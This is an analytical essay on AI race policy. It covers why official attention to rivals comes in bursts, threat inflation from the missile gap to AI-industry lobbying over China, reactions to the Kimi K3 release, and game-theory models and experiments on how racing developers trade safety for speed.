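An accurate estimate of a rival affects policy only if policymakers pay attention to it. Officials can follow only a few of the subjects their agencies report on, and candidates, companies and newspapers compete to influence which ones they follow. Political scientists have studied why official attention comes late and in bursts, and who benefits when it does.

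### Why attention comes in bursts

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay on American concern about pollution, the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and fades, a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. At first the problem worries specialists while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are also confident they can solve the problem quickly. Next they learn what a solution would cost and who benefits from leaving things alone. Interest fades as people become discouraged or bored, and finally another problem takes its place. The agencies founded during the alarm often outlive it. NASA, which Congress created within ten months of Sputnik, is one example.

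Downs observed that conditions are usually worse in the first stage than when the public notices them, so alarm is a poor guide to danger. But he was writing about domestic problems, and he offered no measurements. Unlike pollution, a foreign rival keeps producing dramatic events. Moonshot released K3 eighteen months after DeepSeek released R1, so the cycle can restart before interest from the last round has fully faded.

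The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found a similar pattern in government. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they argued that policy on most subjects barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once, which they called punctuated equilibrium. Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small groups of specialists, agencies and companies who mostly agree about how to see the subject. When an event pushes the issue to the top of the agenda, newcomers arrive with other views and attract more attention, and the old arrangement can collapse within months.

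Jones and Baumgartner tested the idea on federal spending in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). They pooled the yearly percentage changes in each budget category since the 1940s, adjusted for inflation. If a government adjusted spending smoothly to many small, unrelated pieces of news, these changes should roughly follow a normal curve. The actual distribution has a much taller peak near zero and much fatter tails, which means the government made more tiny changes and more enormous ones, and fewer moderate ones, than a normal curve would contain. Jones and other colleagues later found the same shape in the budgets of several other Western democracies.

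Wars and financial crashes can justify sudden spending, so a fat-tailed distribution does not prove that governments respond badly. In *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (2003), Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen compared stages of the political process. They found that changes in election results and news coverage were less extreme than changes in laws and budgets. The harder it was to get a decision through an institution, the more its output came in bursts, which suggests that institutions themselves contribute to the bursts.

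Suppose each month's evidence about a rival justifies one more unit of response, but changing policy requires hearings, a bill and money, so the government acts only when it is twelve units behind. It does nothing for eleven months, then responds with all twelve units at once. The jump will look like panic to anyone who was not following the evidence, although it only makes up for earlier complacency. It becomes panic if the government overshoots. An official who expects Congress to lose interest by spring may be tempted to ask for twenty units instead of twelve.

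Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argued in a 2017 article in *Policy Sciences* that scholars had been too quick to treat disproportionate responses as mistakes. Leaders sometimes choose a response larger than the problem to show resolve or calm the public, and sometimes choose a smaller one to buy time or avoid spreading fear. An outsized response can be worthwhile if the deterrence or public confidence it produces is valuable enough, though a leader who makes that argument should provide some evidence for it. Better intelligence will not prevent a deliberate overreaction, because the leader already knows that the threat is smaller than the response.

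### DeepSeek in Washington

The American discovery of DeepSeek fits the first two stages of Downs's cycle well. In a passage from *Mr. DeepSeek Goes to Washington* that he reprinted in his newsletter, From the New World, Brian Chau (2025) wrote that he heard no one in Washington mention DeepSeek in 2024, and that everything changed in late January 2025. He considered this quick, because he reckoned that common knowledge among AI researchers usually takes about two years to reach Washington.

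Chau is only one witness, and he can report only what he heard. He founded an AI company and in 2024 ran a group that campaigned against AI regulation, so he probably met plenty of lobbyists and congressional staff but few intelligence analysts. Some people in Washington surely knew about DeepSeek, because ChinaTalk, a newsletter with many readers among the capital's China watchers, published a translated interview with its founder in November 2024. Amy Zegart, a scholar of intelligence at Stanford, said in an interview with the Hoover Institution that DeepSeek had taken the government by surprise. This gives Chau some support, but officials can discuss a company and still be surprised by what it releases. A monthly count of mentions of DeepSeek in hearings, memos and briefings would be much stronger evidence than either account.

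Perhaps more importantly, he also wrote that Washington kept the same talking points after January, and the same fixation on export controls and infrastructure. If he is right, the surprise made people more eager for policies they already wanted but did little to make them reconsider which policies they needed.

### Inflated threats and neglected ones

In a democracy, rival politicians, reporters and outside experts ought to expose anyone who exaggerates a foreign danger. Chaim Kaufmann asked why they failed to do so before the American invasion of Iraq, in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004). He suggested several ways to recognise threat inflation:

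- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible;
- worst-case claims on many questions that have little to do with one another;
- a lower standard of proof for alarming evidence than for reassuring evidence;
- circular reasoning, such as treating a ruler's hostility as proof that he has the weapons.

His explanation rested largely on the White House's advantages. It controlled which intelligence the public saw, people gave extra weight to the president's word on foreign affairs, and in the atmosphere after the September 2001 attacks the opposition and the press put up little resistance.

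*American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), edited by A. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, also measures threat inflation against what a disinterested analysis would justify. It collects explanations that do not require anyone to lie. Evidence about a rival may be ambiguous, people overweight vivid dangers, and a whole political class can share a picture of the enemy that nobody thinks to check. The standard of disinterested analysis is hard to apply to AI because many of the people who know most about the technology work for an AI company, own part of one or depend on a donor with views about it.

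Randall Schweller studied the opposite problem, in which states often fail to arm or find allies against a real and growing danger. *Unanswered Threats* (2006) attributes this failure, which he called underbalancing, to divisions at home. Leaders may disagree about whether a threat exists or which threat is worse, or they may be too busy fighting one another to act together. The society may be too divided to accept sacrifices, or the government too weak to demand them. France in the 1930s had most of these problems, and some French conservatives feared communists at home more than they feared Hitler. In Schweller's account, a country can have clear evidence of a threat and still do too little, because each faction thinks the other's remedy would hurt it at home.

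The two theories connect because someone who fears underbalancing has a motive to inflate the threat. Dean Acheson, President Truman's secretary of state, admitted in his memoirs that he and his colleagues made their points "clearer than truth" when they argued for rearmament around 1950. He thought busy citizens would not respond to anything subtler. Such exaggeration can get a divided country to act, but it leaves the public worse informed when the next warning comes.

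### Kennedy and the missile gap

The missile gap reversed the roles in Kaufmann's account, with the opposition raising the alarm in 1960 and the White House trying to calm it. After Sputnik, Eisenhower had said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". In the summer of 1958 Alsop told his newspaper readers that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs in 1960 and the United States 30. On 14 August Kennedy, who was running for re-election in Massachusetts, warned the Senate of a dangerous period in which Soviet missiles would outnumber American ones, and accused the administration of putting the budget ahead of national security.

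Other Democrats with presidential hopes made the same argument, including Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force. His former assistant Thomas Lanphier, a Convair executive, thought the CIA was missing Soviet missile tests, and Convair stood to sell more Atlas missiles if Congress became alarmed. In January 1960 Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates told Congress that the estimates would now describe what the Soviets would probably build, rather than what they could build. This was a better basis for the estimates, but it produced lower figures, which suited an administration that wanted to limit spending. Symington accused the administration of juggling the intelligence to balance the budget.

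That October Kennedy, by then the Democratic nominee, said on television that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, by the former State Department official Greg Thielmann, points out that Kennedy was relying on estimates that the agencies later lowered. Kennedy was at fault for preferring the Air Force's figures, the highest available, to what Eisenhower's officials told him in open and closed hearings, and for presenting a forecast as a certainty. The Soviets never had more ICBMs than the United States during the supposed gap.

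Thielmann notes that nobody has shown that the Air Force or the Democrats knew the figures were wrong, but the Air Force benefited from high estimates of Soviet strength, and the Democrats benefited from quoting them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, added to the alarm by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. In Kaufmann's account, secrecy lets a president exaggerate threats, but here it kept Eisenhower from reassuring the public because he could not publish his spy-plane photographs.

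Kennedy no longer needed the alarm after he won the election, but its effects continued. In February 1961 McNamara told reporters that he saw no missile gap, which embarrassed the White House. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman missiles. He could reasonably argue that these weapons would survive a Soviet attack better than the older ones. But after spending two years telling voters that the country had too few missiles, he would have found it awkward to ask for fewer.

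### Selling the race with China

In the late 2010s, American technology companies began to use competition with China in much the same way. In 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly any mental task.) One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". The next year Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes both episodes, drawing on a paper its writer wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, Shakeel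 Hashim and Coleman Snell.

Their evidence mostly pairs what companies said about China with what they asked the government for. Companies that sell to the military cited China when asking for military spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI, and Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement saying America "must win the AI war". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's AI plan and used the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules on training data.

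Opponents of regulation invoked China the most. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements with a similar message in 2025. Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws used the slogan "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Lawfare. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also launched a political fund that has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they say would help China win. Ordinary lobbying budgets are far smaller. In the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI $1 million, both records for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

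Some of the people making this argument think it works. Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour AI regulation change their position when he brings up China, Responsible Statecraft reported. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses tied lightly regulated AI to American values and that several senators then made the same connection. By a hearing in May 2025, both parties had adopted the idea of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican Ted Cruz saying that America has to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell saying "we want to win against China". None of this proves that the companies persuaded the senators, who had worried about China for years before AI companies raised the subject.

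The race argument also came from outside the companies trying to avoid regulation. In 2021, a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Researchers and donors who worried about catastrophic AI accidents supported the chip controls that President Biden later imposed, as did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, backed two of the think tanks involved.

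Ó hÉigeartaigh uses the term "dangerous fiction" for the strongest version of the story, in which two countries race for a decisive and permanent advantage. His article in The Wire China is titled *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. As evidence, Transformer reports that Beijing's main AI plan concentrates on spreading applications through industry and never mentions AGI, and that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise compute. Several Chinese companies do say they want AGI, though they have a fraction of the money that U.S. companies have.

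This is decent evidence about what the Chinese government wants, but much weaker evidence about how far behind Chinese models are, since a company can close the gap without a national plan to do so, and Moonshot released K3 after the article came out. The research shows a pattern of advocacy but doesn't measure its effect on any law. Much of the advocacy is also not quite threat inflation. China may be as close as the opponents of SB 1047 believed, but that wouldn't show that safety tests in California would slow American companies enough to matter.

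### How much to believe an interested party

Companies may be right about a threat even when the warning serves their interests. The Soviet missile force was small because the Soviets decided to wait for a better missile, not because Convair had an interest in selling missiles. An official who dismissed every warning from someone who stood to gain would also have few experts left to consult.

A speaker's interests affect how much weight an unsupported warning deserves. Suppose an official gives a threat a 30% chance of being real, then hears a warning from a company that profits from alarm. If that company would warn 95% of the time when the threat was real and 90% of the time when it was not, its warning should raise the official's estimate only to about 31%. If the warning instead came from a company that would lose sales by giving it, and that would warn 60% of the time when the threat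 was real but only 10% when it was not, the estimate should rise to 72%. The same reasoning applies to reassurance, which is stronger evidence when it comes from a company that profits from alarm. If either company offers test results or documents that outsiders can check, its motives matter much less.

### Rival lessons from Kimi K3

Several interested parties responded to the release of Kimi K3 within eleven days in July 2026. On 17 July, the day after the release, David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, called the model's results "concerning" and blamed bans on data centres and a push for federal approval of new models. "This is how you lose the AI race", he wrote. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests, as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) noted.

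Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued instead that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, and that such models discourage investment in AI. He also wrote that the administration's best move would be to create "regulatory risk" around the Chinese ones, though he later said he had meant this as a prediction, not advice, News Anyway reported. Sacks replied that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. Kristian Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, countered that free models pose little threat to investment if customers still pay for the best ones, and that if customers stop paying, that is ordinary competition.

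On 22 July the Little Tech Association, which represents about 200 small companies, asked the president not to cut them off from Chinese open models. One member said a ban would make hundreds of companies "shut down immediately", according to Herald Business's *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. Google and OpenAI added their names that weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei published a reply on 27 July.

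| Party | Main stake | What it wanted after K3 |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | AI investor and White House adviser | Fewer rules for American developers, and no government campaign against open models |
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models | Tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests, but no ban on open models |
| OpenAI | Sells access to mostly closed models | A national framework for testing models and managing their risks |
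| Nvidia | Sells chips that run both kinds of model | No early restrictions on open models |
| Little Tech Association | Members build products on cheap open models | Continued access to Chinese models |

Most of the positions in the table match the companies' business interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) made the same point, noting that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify. OpenAI signed the letter, but both it and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Both accounts could be true, because action against distillation would restrict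 some Chinese companies without banning open-weight models.

Both camps made admissions that did not help them, and these deserve extra weight. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield companies like his from competition, and he wanted safety tests that would apply to Anthropic's own models. The Nvidia letter conceded that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. The two sides still disagreed about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. The letter said they do, but Amodei doubted it, especially for biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence would take years. He wanted tests to decide the question.

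K3 did not visibly change anyone's mind. Sacks had argued against regulation for years, and Amodei presented his measures as ones he had long supported. K3 may have confirmed sound views in both cases, or both men may have been ready to find confirmation in almost anything. Either way, an official could learn little about K3 from their strengthened convictions. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the Times, reports that the White House considered sanctions and other restrictions that summer, then backed off for the time being. Schweller's theory predicts hesitation from elites this divided, but that hesitation would count as underbalancing only if the restrictions were worth having.

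### Who gains from calm

Nvidia benefits from calm about China as well as from openness. The more Washington fears Chinese AI, the fewer chips it is likely to let Nvidia sell there. The company has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, has also opposed stronger controls. Their case has some merit, since Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips have more reason to make their own, but the policy they favor would also allow more sales. Investors frightened by K3 sold Nvidia shares, although Semafor thought the model was pretty good news for shareholders because it needs so many of the company's chips.

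The same person can encourage alarm about one danger and calm about another. Sacks warned that America might lose to China, and in the same dispute dismissed proposed safety controls as the product of "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". Amodei worries about both dangers, but Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May he had said China was still six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

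A closed laboratory that wants restrictions on Chinese models has conflicting incentives. It gains if officials think those models are dangerously good, but also if investors think they are not good enough to replace its own. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at share prices that depended on investors believing that nobody else could offer models as good. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* observed that many of the people guiding the discussion of AI had reason to make the best open models seem less capable.

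## Why governments sprint when the race is close and ease off when ahead

Even a government with perfect estimates and no lobbyists would change its effort as a rival caught up or fell back. Economists explained why in the 1980s by modelling companies racing for a patent. Their models help distinguish a sensible change of pace from panic or complacency. For example, a burst of spending when a rival draws level may be justified.

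### Races for a patent

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two companies that must each accumulate a fixed amount of knowledge to win a patent. In every period, a company can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps for more than twice the price of one. It knows how far both companies had got by the end of the last period, but not what its rival is doing now. If both finish in the same period, the one with more knowledge wins, and if they are level, each has an equal chance.

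Suppose the patent is worth $20 million, one step costs $1 million, two steps cost $4 million, and the leader has one step left. The table shows the Nash equilibrium, the pair of plans where neither company can do better by changing only its own plan.

| Follower's position | What the leader does | What the follower does |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Takes two steps | Takes two steps |
| One step behind | Takes one step (40% of the time) or two (60%) | Gives up (70%) or takes two steps (30%) |
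| Two or more steps behind | Takes one step | Gives up |

When rivals are level, both sprint, because a company that took one step would lose to a rival that took two. Each pays $4 million for an even chance of the prize, though one company alone could have finished for $1 million. A follower one step back can draw level only by sprinting while the leader goes slowly. It would always sprint if the leader always went slowly, and it would give up if the leader always sprinted, in which case the leader would be wasting money. So both have to be unpredictable. A follower two steps back cannot catch up in time, so it gives up and the leader saves its money. The same pattern holds further from the finish, as long as half the prize still covers the cost of sprinting all the way.

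In these models, a follower stays in the race only while it has some chance of becoming the favourite. Secrecy can provide that chance, because the follower can sprint before the leader finds out. If the leader finds out in half the time, half the lead is enough to make the follower quit, and if there is no delay, almost any lead is enough. Luck can also give the follower a chance when research has separate stages, because a follower that makes the first breakthrough jumps ahead, and the former leader may then drop out.

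A government that is ahead can safely ease off only if it would notice a rival's sprint in time to respond. It should also expect a rival state to be less likely than a rival company to give up when behind, because a country with the second-best AI can still use it throughout its economy and army, while the loser of a patent race gets nothing.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which both rivals can see who is ahead, and effort improves the odds of moving forward without guaranteeing it. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) has a similar result, with both companies stepping up their research if the follower catches up. In these models, a leader who eases off still works harder than its rival.

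In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues examined how competition affects companies' incentive to innovate. Suppose a company with a technological lead earns $30 million, the laggard earns nothing, and level companies earn $10 million each. Pulling ahead is worth an extra $20 million. If fiercer price competition cuts the profits of level companies to $2 million, pulling ahead is worth $28 million, so they have more reason to innovate. Economists call this the escape-competition effect. For the laggard, however, fiercer competition cuts the reward for catching up from $10 million to $2 million. By analogy, two governments have more reason to sprint if they would feel unsafe at parity.

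### People racing in laboratories

Experiments support parts of this theory. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people run 470 races closely based on the 1983 model. Players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in each round, and each gained a little extra knowledge if both invested. Average effort was about 1.7 when players were level, 1.5 when they were ahead and 0.9 when they were behind. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

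The theory predicts that ranking, but many followers kept paying when they should have quit at once, since all of them started at least two steps behind. Leaders also spent more than they needed to. Play moved closer to the theory in the second half of the sessions, after people had run several races, but governments rarely get that kind of practice.

Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) tested the Harris and Vickers model in an experiment and found limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, effort mostly did not vary with the gap as predicted, and widening gaps did not push followers out of the race. Kassab and Xie summarise a later experiment by Aghion and other colleagues, in which stronger competition made players who were level invest more and those who were behind invest less.

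Theory and two of these three experiments suggest that close rivals will compete hard, but there is much less reason to expect a rival that has fallen behind to give up. A leader that relaxes because it expects its rival to give up soon is relying on the part of the theory that the experiments supported least.

### Safety as a way to gain speed

The patent models measure effort in money. In an AI race, a developer can also go faster by taking fewer precautions, and a resulting accident could harm everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice.

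Each team has some capability and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

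Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by an amount *L*, and the leader picks safety *s*. To overtake, the follower has to set its own safety just below *s* − *L*. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost *s* − *L*, so overtaking is worth almost *s* − *L* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The follower therefore stays back as long as

*s* − *L* ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *L*/*e*.

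The leader chooses the highest safety level that does not tempt the follower to overtake, which is *L*/*e*, capped at 1. Less caution would add danger without improving the leader's chance of winning.

With enmity at 0.8, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower could overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, and overtaking would then be worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.25. The leader would need a lead of 0.8 to feel secure enough to choose complete safety.

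The leader acts on the lead it thinks it has, so a false report that the lead has halved cuts safety as much as a real loss would. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the teams know the true gap. The table extends their model to cases where the leader is mistaken, again with enmity at 0.8. It assumes that the follower knows the true gap and can see what the leader is doing.

| Real lead | Lead the leader believes it has | Leader's safety level | Who wins | Chance of disaster |
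|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Leader | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Leader | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Leader | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Follower, with safety just under 0.3 | About 70% |

A leader that underestimates its lead raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75% for no benefit, because it would have won anyway. If it overestimates its lead, it loses the race, and its expected result, judged by its own values, falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, although the chance of disaster hardly changes.

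These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, every unit of safety means a unit of speed lost, but some safety work also makes a product more useful. The model also has a single decision-maker on each side, whereas in the United States companies choose most of their own precautions and the government influences them through rules and deadlines. Still, the basic mechanism is easy to recognise in David Sacks's response to Kimi K3.

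A longer lead may also be less reassuring than the formula implies. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when a state uses a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off on using the technology unless it catches up. But when hostility is high, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous.

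### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people take more risks when they fall behind. Participants raced in pairs and chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

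The two researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and both failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. When the researchers explored the data afterwards, they found that the most reliable predictor of those choices was a rival's unsafe move. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8.

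The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safety, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe choice, the effect disappeared or reversed slightly. Only the player who took a risk was exposed to it, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people treat a danger they share with a rival.

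Followers sped up in this experiment but slowed down in the patent races, probably because followers in the patent races had to pay for every step, while in this experiment the fast option earned more immediately and nobody could leave. A government that is behind may face either situation. It may hesitate if catching up requires enormous spending on chips, but it has little reason to hesitate if it only has to drop a few safety tests.

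### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues reached a surprising conclusion about intelligence on rivals, which was that more of it can make a race more dangerous. Take two teams with enmity 1 whose capabilities could be anything from 0 to 2. Their formulas give no chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. But when capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts corners if its rival is close. (At low enmity, public knowledge can be the safer of the two.)

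Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that this depends on how decisive the race is. In the earlier model, the team with the higher score always won. They let luck play a part, so that the chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × *d*)),

where *d* is how far a state's score exceeds its rival's, e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a score advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20.

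In the model, public information leads states to compete less when they discover they are far apart, and to cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. The second effect is stronger only in very decisive races, where a small sacrifice of safety can settle who wins. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, was above about 6, and less dangerous below that. For most races, then, good intelligence about a rival should reduce the risk.

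The atomic bomb is an example of rising decisiveness. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it spent heavily on building one. Fear of a German bomb drove the work, and Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he would have "done nothing for the bomb".

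Their reading of the missile race is less convincing. They argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous build-up by credibly revealing its capabilities, but Khrushchev wanted to hide the truth about them. Public information may make the two sides safer overall and still not appeal to the weaker one. The American response was also mainly an expensive build-up, and the example does not show how much safety the United States gave up for speed.

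It is not yet clear how decisive the AI race is. Kimi K3 is evidence against a very decisive race, since a company with less money got close to the leaders. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that believing hype about rapid, certain progress could raise risk needlessly. They cited the excitement over language models in 2023, which they contrasted with the views of experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Progress since then has made that a poor example, but the warning still applies to any lead that people wrongly believe to be decisive.

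Danger in the model also rises if safety depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, as it would if both countries tested powerful AI systems. Each country then bears the burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival. With enmity at 0.9 and neither country knowing its own capability, each chooses a safety level 45% lower when both contribute equally to overall safety than when only the winner's precautions count.

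### Whether rivals can hold back

Models from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether a race is inevitable, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what governments care about. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, any state that pauses alone loses ground, so every state reduces safety to the minimum. That result follows almost directly from the definition of security, which includes no penalty for a disaster.

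*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that face a shared danger, which depends on how far the most capable AI has moved ahead of safety research. Each company continuously chooses a speed between zero and the maximum. At intermediate levels of danger, racing at full speed and holding back together are both equilibria, so each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all make it easier to hold back. But even if safety research advanced almost as fast as development could, both companies might still race. A false belief that a rival is racing could therefore start a race that neither side wanted.

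*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, one ahead of the other, and calculates how bad a disaster or a defeat must be before pausing serves each state's own interest. The leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners. Nearly all these models have only two players. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, so an agreement between two leaders might leave out a reckless programme.

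### The argument from a decisive lead

The best argument for reacting strongly to a rival's advance is that a narrow lead in AI might become permanent. If AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI, a country a few months ahead could keep widening its lead. It might then be able to disable its rival's weapons or dominate the rival's economy before the rival could respond. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world".

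A government can recover from wasted money but perhaps not from a decisive defeat, so it should act on even a small chance that the threat is real. Waiting for strong evidence would be reckless, because that evidence might come too late. Someone who accepts these premises cannot dismiss this argument as panic. Alsop reasoned the same way about the missile gap.

An expected-harm calculation shows how much the argument depends on leaving out the danger of haste. Suppose losing a decisive race would do a country 80 units of harm and an AI disaster would do it 100, in line with an enmity of 0.8. A sprint costs 1 unit in money. If the threat is real, sprinting reduces the chance of losing from 50% to 25%, which prevents 20 units of harm on average; otherwise it prevents none. In either case, haste raises the chance of a disaster. For simplicity, the table adds the harms and the money together.

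| Extra chance of disaster from haste | Total expected cost of sprinting | Sprint only if the chance of a real threat is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 unit | 5% |
| 2 percentage points | 3 units | 15% |
| 5 percentage points | 6 units | 30% |
| 10 percentage points | 11 units | 55% |
| 20 percentage points | 21 units | Never worthwhile |

If haste is harmless, a 5% chance that the threat is real is enough to justify sprinting. If haste adds five percentage points to the chance of disaster, the threat has to be 30% likely. A 5% chance would still not be enough if the stakes were higher. If defeat and disaster were both ten times as bad, the financial cost of sprinting would hardly matter, but because of the added danger, the government should still sprint only if the threat has more than about a 25% chance of being real.

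Haste probably adds some danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), point out that if development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI can help with safety research for only half as long before a more capable one replaces it, so safety research would have made less progress by the time AI reached any given level of capability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula in which safety improves quickly at first and then more slowly. If the chance that a system is safe after *t* years of work is 1 − e^(−*t*), cutting three years to two lowers it from 95% to 86%, but cutting two years to one lowers it to 63%, so a sprint is most dangerous for a country that already has little time to spare.

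Supporters of sprinting have two good replies. First, a rival who wins may be more careless. If a rival's AI were 20 percentage points more likely to cause a disaster, preventing the rival's victory would save another 5 units whenever the threat was real, and the 30% in the table would fall to 24%. Second, sprinting now could give a country a lead that it later uses to slow down and work on safety, as it would in Armstrong and colleagues' model. That works only if the leader does slow down, which will be hard if it cannot tell how far behind its rival is or if another alarm comes first.

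The calculation also assumes that a government can respond forcefully only by developing AI faster. A government can instead spend heavily on protecting its laboratories from theft or its power grid from attack. This doesn't add the risks of rushing, so the government can reasonably do it on a much smaller chance that the threat is real.

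## How slow policy turns corrections into swings

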